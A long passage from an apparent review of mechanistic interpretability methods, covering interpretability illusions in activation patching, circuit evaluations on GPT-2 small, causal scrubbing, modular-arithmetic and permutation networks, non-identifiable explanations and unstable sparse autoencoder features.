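Models may also represent a variable as a direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a 2023 method, uses trial and adjustment to find a direction where copying just that part of the activation from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. If this copying also works on new prompts, that suggests the direction carries the variable when the model runs normally.

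In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the rest of the model uses only the second one, doubling its value. The activations are (1, 0) on the original prompt and (5, 0) on the other prompt. Only the first neuron distinguishes the prompts, and it can't affect the output.

Now patch along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components of 1/√2 and 5/√2 along d, a difference of 4/√2. Adding that much of d to the original activation gives:

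(1, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction only | (3, 2) | 4 |

The output is 0 on both prompts, so the patch produced the 4. It transferred the difference in the first neuron to the second and activated a pathway that neither prompt uses.

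Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names, both in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how far patching each direction lowered the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name gets the higher logit on average.

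| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part corresponds to the first neuron in the example. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so most of its activation space can't affect the output. In the residual stream, the researchers counted whatever the name movers don't read as disconnected. Removing the disconnected part made little difference to the residual stream direction's effect, which suggests that this direction is real, but it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of something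 the MLP had learned.

This may explain why fact edits work in so many layers. For an MLP activation x, a ROME edit adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly x points in a chosen direction. Changing x along one direction has almost the same form. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found changes of this kind that closely matched ROME's edits. When they removed the disconnected part of these changes, the changes had almost no effect on the answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the edit, since editing is supposed to change the model, but they object to inferring from the edit's success that the layer held the fact.

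Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. Their example, a small network from the original paper, has the two neurons above plus a third that copies the input, so an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The network adds twice the second neuron to the third, so the output always equals the input.

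Everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal. Patching its activation from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this neuron's direction counts as disconnected, because lowering the second neuron's activation can cancel a rise in the third's. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, patching raised the output only to 1.8, so the third neuron would count as an illusion under this test.

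That result depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues did not restore its normal length, although they say that the original code did. Restoring it changes the output to 5 and the third neuron passes, contrary to their statement that this would make the apparent illusion worse. The diagonal direction also passes, however, so the test still can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one. This is weak evidence about an MLP with 768 outputs, because the network here has only one.

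Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP patch lowered the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several components often contribute to one answer. Wu and colleagues point out that each search on facts used only one pair, so the direction may have been trained only to produce one answer. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME.

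The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out. In the two-neuron example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives −4, which offsets the 4 from the diagonal. They think such cancellation is unlikely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. A dormant pathway may be a useful discovery for controlling a model, but the −8% for the whole MLP and the result with random weights are strong reasons not to credit the direction when explaining an ordinary run.

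Later researchers have heeded the warning. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to patch in the residual stream, and chooses directions by their independence from one another instead of their effect on the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches of the whole activation at the same place. It notes that patching even the residual stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so the search can exaggerate a direction's effect even when the direction is real. The paper also shows that a patch can activate an inactive pathway even if it is no larger than the natural difference between two prompts, so checking the patch's size won't rule this out.

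### Which cue carried each claim

The size of an intervention's effect was the main cue in all three cases, though other evidence made two of the claims more convincing.

| Claim | Cues that carried it | Test that exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shows which layers store a fact | Size of the restoration effect, and its match with edit success on average | Comparing tracing with edit success for each fact separately |
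| About four neurons express a fact | Effect of changing the neurons, and their activity on texts about the fact | Running the same search on grammar, and counting how often the model's answer changed |
| A direction that changes the answer when patched carries the variable | Size of the patching effect | Removing the disconnected part, patching the whole activation, and using random weights |

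## Case reports: circuits and algorithms that later tests revised

Each account in this section explains a behavior as a series of steps that a person could follow by hand, which was much of its appeal. Laboratory experiments suggest that people find evidence more convincing when it forms a story, so such accounts need tests that don't depend on how well they read. Researchers who ran such tests seldom found an account entirely false. More often, it left out much of what the network does or held for only some prompts or networks.

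### The "Mary" circuit and the model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit by its average score on a task where GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one more than 99% of the time. A circuit can do well on that measure without explaining any of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce those mistakes.

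For each prompt, they compared the model's choice (the candidate answer with the highest logit) with the circuit's choice. They calculated how often the two matched, separately for prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. To match on an error, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer.

An overall agreement rate would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of those errors.

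Besides the original circuit, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits from three automated methods, which search for a small set of connections that keeps the output close to the model's. These are the results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
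| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The automated methods score a circuit on how well it matches the model's whole output, including mistakes, so a bias toward right answers in the scoring can't explain their results. The gap exists partly because errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in a follow-up with ACDC, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

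Another possible explanation is that the model's errors tend to have small margins. If the wrong name leads by only 0.1 logits, almost any disturbance can reverse the choice, however good the circuit is. To test this, the researchers tried to pair each error with a prompt the model answered correctly by about the same margin, and were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors. The 26-head circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct choices and only 14.8% of the errors. The gap for EAP-IG narrowed from 57 to 40 percentage points. On this task, a gap remained for every circuit and ablation method they tried.

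On other tasks, close calls explain more of the gap between how often a circuit matches a model's correct answers and how often it matches its errors. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of a Llama model's connections matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with leads as small as those of the errors, the circuit matched 46.7%, so it no longer matched correct answers more often than errors.

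The gap between a circuit's match rates on correct answers and on errors can also shrink because the circuit gets worse at matching the correct answers. On a task about documenting Python functions, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap for a hand-built circuit from 41 points to 8, mainly because its match rate on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. But a circuit can reproduce many of a model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

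### What the circuit was missing

To find out what the 26-head circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 pairs of a head and a token position and added 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on prompts the model answered correctly fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%.

Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Another test shifted the original circuit's scores toward the repeated name until the circuit lost the same number of correct answers, and this reproduced only 20%. The added heads therefore help determine which prompts go wrong, rather than only making errors more likely. But the improved circuit has more than three times as many head-position pairs as the original, so it is much harder to summarize.

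Part of what the original three-step procedure left out is the role of the object being given. In "Courtney gave a bone to", some of the added heads pass on information from the word "bone". This changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. When the researchers substituted information from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. For 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed.

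*Failure by Interference* (2025) gives a similar explanation for language models' mistakes with parentheses. Some heads and neurons reliably promote the right answer, others promote wrong ones, and the model fails when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. An account that includes only the reliable components would leave out the cause of these mistakes.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found a sparse autoencoder feature that predicted GPT-2 small's errors, but removing the feature did not reduce them. The model failed to choose the right name on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys" and that this interfered with its choice of name. When the researchers removed the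 feature, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Across five random sets of prompts, the model always failed on most of the "keys" sentences, but this feature was the best predictor of failure in only one set.

This study removed the feature at only one layer, so the confusion could still occur elsewhere. The scoring may also explain the result. The model could write any word, and "the keys to" often continues with "the", which would count as a failure even if the model had not confused the names.

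### Published circuits as statistical hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits, including the one for "Mary", against three strict standards:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
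- **Minimality:** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing most connections that researchers have added at random.

Two of the circuits came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the right answer was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
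| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The "Mary" circuit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test detected no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss violations. The induction and documentation circuits are also fairly small and come from toy transformers, which may have made them easier to describe well.

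All of the circuits differed clearly from random selections of connections. The "Mary" and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's scores better than at least 90% of random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside it.

But Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the "Mary" circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model's scores. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the "Mary" circuit is too small, because it can contain connections that hardly affect the average score and still lack heads that produce the model's mistakes.

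### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

These tests show whether researchers have found the right set of components, but not whether each component does what they claim it does. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a way to test those claims too. It starts from the idea that any precise account of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component only checks whether a number is above 3, then replacing its activation with one from another input whose number is above 3 should not hurt the network's performance.

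Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the results, and component C doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), a simplified version of the test works like this:

1. **Replace A's activation** with its activation on a random input that gives the same result for A's check, such as (8, 0, 4).
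2. **Replace B's activation** with its activation on a different input that gives the same result for B's check, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. **Replace C's activation** with its activation on any input at all.
4. **Run D** on this mixture and measure the network's loss.

In a deeper network, the procedure works backward from the output and makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all at the same time. The researchers repeat this with many random inputs and calculate:

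share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss when the activations or outputs being explained come from random inputs. A perfect account recovers 100%, because the swaps don't change the loss.

### A parenthesis checker and induction heads

The Redwood team first tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had earlier concluded that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that no parenthesis is left open along the way.

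| Claims tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| These three heads pass the results of these checks to the output | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the first row, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The broad outline held up better than the details, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The 0% baseline was a network that was confidently wrong about many strings, so even a poor explanation could score well above zero. At a score of 72%, the scrubbed network had a higher loss than a constant guess based on how common balanced strings were. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew what such numbers meant.

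The simple account of induction heads, in which they rely on one first-layer head to find the token to copy, did much worse. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using text where induction was likely to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received random text, which left a difference of 0.053 to explain. The researchers divided the account into claims about what an induction head looks for (its query), what it matches against at earlier tokens (their keys), and what it copies (their values).

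| Part of the simple account | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The query depends only on the current token | 51% |
| The key depends only on the previous token, through one particular head | 79% |
| The value depends only on the token being copied | 90% |
| All three claims together | 35% |

The researchers then revised the account. They first allowed for the average effect of every head in the first layer, which raised the combined score to 62%. Next they let the query and key depend on the last three tokens, which raised it to 76% because the heads could match a longer phrase instead of a single token. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and treating them as if they attended only to the current token raised the score to 86%.

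The original idea therefore described something real but left out most of the information that determines where the heads attend. Some of the researchers behind the induction-head study roughly predicted the simple account's score when the Redwood team asked them to guess it.

Saanum (2025) later found that context also matters in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where five induction heads generally use the text before a repeated token to choose among the tokens that followed it earlier. Induction heads still matter, however. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that ablating a small number of them lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%.

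The induction circuit did best of the discovered circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests, which checked only which connections belonged to the circuit. Causal scrubbing also tested what information those connections carried, so it could show that an explanation of the circuit was wrong even if the connections had been correctly identified.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. If the property named in the hypothesis usually occurs together with the one the network uses, swapping activations by the wrong property will barely affect the network's performance. A vague hypothesis can also score well because it allows fewer swaps. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes its score the most.

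Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the negative results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. That is a strong reaction to tests on two small networks, especially since revising the explanation of induction more than doubled its score. Others have worried that the method sets too high a standard for calling something a circuit.

### Adding numbers on a clock

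Small networks trained on arithmetic should be easier to explain, because mathematicians understand the task completely and researchers can test every input. One of the best-known accounts is of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

An ordinary clock shows how this works. To add 9 and 5, turn 9 hours (270°) and then 5 more (150°). The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how far it is from that position:

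score for c = cos(ω(a + b − c))

Here ω sets how far each hour turns the hand. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But with 113 hours, the next number scores 0.998, almost a tie. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock that turns 40 times as fast, the next number scores −0.61, while the right answer still scores 1.

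Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same pattern in newly trained networks. In a simple design, these waves accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the weights that take in the numbers and produce the answer. Removing the parts that are essential under this account raised the average loss from 0.00002 to 5.95, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only those parts gave a loss of 0.007, which is still low but hundreds of times the original, so the account explains most but not all of the computation.

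This account has held up well because it makes exact predictions about the weights and the scores, and because removing the predicted parts does much more harm than removing others. Yip and colleagues (2024) later explained how the network's simple neurons approximate the multiplication in the formula, and used that explanation to calculate limits on the network's error.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks do modular addition with a different method, the pizza algorithm. It averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the point halfway between 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because their average is the center of the circle. The network can then get the answer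 from other circles, which space the numbers differently.

Both methods place numbers on circles, so finding circles in a network's weights doesn't show which method the network uses. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to use either method, or several at once.

### Two accounts of the same permutation network

Chughtai and colleagues argued that adding on a clock is one case of a more general method. They trained networks to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and performing two in a row always gives one of the 120. Each network receives two permutations, a and b, and must identify their combination.

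Mathematicians can represent each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for permutations a and b gives the matrix for their combination. For clock addition, the corresponding matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well it matches the product.

The researchers had several kinds of evidence for their theory. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The input weights consisted almost entirely of the predicted matrix entries. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the main product matrix, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. Replacing the neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

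Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but argued instead that the neurons track where individual objects go. For example, a neuron might detect whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. One input gives the place where the first permutation sends that object, and the other gives the place that the second permutation moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the object ends up in place 5.

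The network represents the places with numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and reverses the signs for one of the inputs. If the first permutation sends the object to place 2, the first input is 2. If the second permutation moves place 2 to place 5, the second input is −2, and the two cancel. If it moves place 4 to place 5 instead, the second input is 2 and the sum is 4. A sum of zero therefore means that the two permutations together send the object to place 5, and 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. The account is named after cosets, which here are sets of permutations that all send a given object to the same place.

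Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both the matrix multiplication account and the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with those from matrix multiplication, so a match with those scores doesn't show which account is correct. Removing parts that are important in both accounts doesn't show this either.

A better test is a change whose result only one account predicts. In the coset account, a sum of zero means yes, but the neurons in these networks also turn negative sums into zero, so a sum of −4 looks the same as a yes. If the account is right, using the sum's absolute value instead should help, because only a true yes would then give zero. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell. As the account also predicts, reversing the signs of one input reduced accuracy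 to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the network. A year later, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier studies had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices rearrange the same way permutations rearrange objects. For five objects, the vectors can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. This explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw neurons tracking where objects go.

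Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also used a stricter test, turning the explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers for each pair of permutations. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right for that pair. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

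The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the researchers trained, in a third of the time needed to test every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, a weaker guarantee could mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the calculation is too cautious. Researchers still study the task, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses Stander and colleagues' setup.

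### Refuted, incomplete, or right about less

| Account | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A "cryptographic keys" feature makes GPT-2 small choose the wrong name | Refuted at the layer tested |
| Networks combine permutations by multiplying full matrices | Probably refuted, though the matrices are related to what the networks learn |
| Networks combine permutations by tracking cosets | Incomplete |
| Induction heads match one token, using one earlier head | Incomplete |
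| Three heads check whether parentheses balance | Incomplete in its details |
| 26 heads pick the right name in the "Mary" task | Right mainly about the model's correct answers |
| Networks add numbers by rotating around a clock | Right about some networks |

Some of these outcomes depend on how broad the claim is. The 26-head circuit doesn't explain everything GPT-2 small does on these sentences, but it explains fairly well how the model usually gets the name right. Predicting the model's mistakes requires the broader account.

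These cases can't show how often circuit explanations fail. Researchers retest famous circuits because other work depends on them and the code, prompts and list of heads are already available. An equally flawed account of an obscure behavior may never get a second test. Retests that find a problem may also be easier to publish than those that don't. But an account may have become famous because its evidence was better than usual, so less-studied circuits could fail more or less often than these examples suggest.

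## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Much of the evidence about the permutation networks fitted two explanations, until one team designed an experiment that could tell them apart. Such an experiment may not always exist, and several explanations of a network could pass every test researchers normally use.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. If all you know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, their sum is identifiable but neither number is. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits what researchers can measure by reading and changing activations. Identifiability depends partly on the tests available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing them won't show which is which, but a magnet will.

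### Two circuits in four units

Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four units, and each replaces negative values with zero:

- A = a − b
- B = b − a
- C = a + b
- D = a + b − 1

The output is A + B + C − 2D, and the network answers yes if this is above 0.5.

| a, b | A | B | C | D | A + B only | C − 2D only | Full output |
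|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units A and B alone give the right answer on every input, and so do C and D alone, but the two pairs use different methods. A detects "a without b" and B detects "b without a", while C and D together check for "at least one, but not both". A researcher who found either pair could report a circuit that always agrees with the network. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't settle which to report, because both have two units. Of the 16 possible sets of units, six give the right answer on every input, including the full network, and no unit belongs to all six.

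The meaning of a unit can be ambiguous too. Unit C takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", C detects whether at least one input is 1, but if only 2 counts, it detects whether both inputs are 1. Either reading can be part of an account of the full network that gets all four answers right, because the other units distinguish the remaining cases.

The correct description here is that the network uses both pairs at once (overdetermination). This is harder to discover in a larger network, because circuits overlap and nobody can test every set of components.

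### Counting the explanations of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of small trained networks. The main example was a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

Starting from circuits, they listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that computed XOR without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

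They also started from algorithms, taking two ways of computing XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after about four functions.

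Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list every circuit in it, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts depend on debatable choices. The researchers treated every feature as a yes-or-no variable and every step as a logic gate. They judged circuits only by their answers, which is a weak test. They also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so in the four-unit network, C and D would count as four different circuits, depending on whether A, B, both or neither were added. They counted one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But they left out many larger circuits and any interpretation that spread a gate over several neurons, which made the counts too low. The finding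 that the usual criteria almost never left just one explanation is more important than the figure of 45,500, which doesn't mean much by itself.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

Language models have far too many possible circuits to list. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers instead kept the task the same and changed how common the words were. The task was copying. After a sequence of random words in the pattern "A B C D ... A B C", the model should write D.

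The researchers drew words from four frequency bands and from a control mixture weighted by how often each word occurs in the training data. They ran ACDC, an automated search method, three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of the model's connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. The researchers also measured overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. In that model, overlap averaged 0.366 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.385 for repeated runs on the same band. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so someone could have concluded that the models copy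 rare words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with the strict core (the connections found in all five conditions) and added the connections found in only one condition. If those added connections were specialized, they should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the benefit to their own band. In models above 70 million parameters, swapping activations between prompts from different bands worked about as well as swapping them within a band.

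A larger core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in models above 70 million parameters. The strict core recovered only 14% in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. The four-unit network suggests a possible reason. If one search keeps A and B and another keeps C and D, both circuits work but share no units.

### A loose test and a positive control

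The same study shows how a common way of testing circuits can hide these problems. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head 1 to head 2. An edge-level test keeps that connection and ablates head 1's other outgoing connections unless they are also in the circuit. A source-level test is looser because it keeps everything head 1 sends, including signals to components outside the circuit. In the largest model, the strict core was about 12% accurate on the edge-level test and scored 85 percentage points higher on the source-level test. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. According to the paper, most circuit studies use the looser kind of test, so they may make an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

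The researchers found that rare and common words share a mechanism. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLPs.

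The researchers then applied the same search and transfer tests to these six models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This positive control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. But the researchers had built in a large difference, so the tests could still miss a subtle one. The researchers also treated each connection as a single unit across all token positions and did not examine features inside components.

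A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that connections specific to one band helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Circuits for different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs did, so there was less apparent specialization to explain.

These results are less discouraging than those from the tiny networks because the circuits, though they varied, shared the induction mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern were in the strict core. The study doesn't settle whether the models have several independent routes or one route that ACDC draws a different boundary around each time.

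### Features that change with the autoencoder

A circuit also depends on the units a researcher uses to describe it. If those units are sparse autoencoder features, the choice of autoencoder matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find features that are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

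The researchers first added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations carried information the smaller one had missed, while a feature that made the reconstruction worse mostly duplicated features already there. The larger autoencoders had both types, so the smaller ones were incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

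Larger autoencoders have a different problem, because they may learn a feature for each combination of properties instead of one for each property. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger autoencoder might learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with a single feature. Training favors using few features at a time, so it favors the nine combinations even though they add no information.

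Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the features, so the Einstein feature may contain something its parts don't capture.

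Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starting weights. The features of one older type of autoencoder varied less with the starting weights.

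More training data helps sparse autoencoders learn the same features, but good performance doesn't guarantee that they have. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that the features of two such autoencoders converge as data increases, but the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features. The other studies cast doubt on the second assumption.

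Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Two people can describe the same position on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which unstable features clustered in small regions of activation space that did recur, which suggests that the features were different axes for the same regions. A researcher could then claim that a region matters without claiming that any one feature in it is a unit the model itself uses.

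### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter test. A researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether patching the activations that stand for its variables changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This requires an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into coordinates that stand for the variables. The definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps, but distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only linear ones, so each variable must correspond to one or more directions in activation space.

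Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Every input produces different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
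4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the original input from its activations, like a lookup table, and compute what the algorithm would do. The third lets it select an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore run the algorithm itself, so a perfect match provides no information about the network. Probes that memorize their labels cause the same kind of problem.

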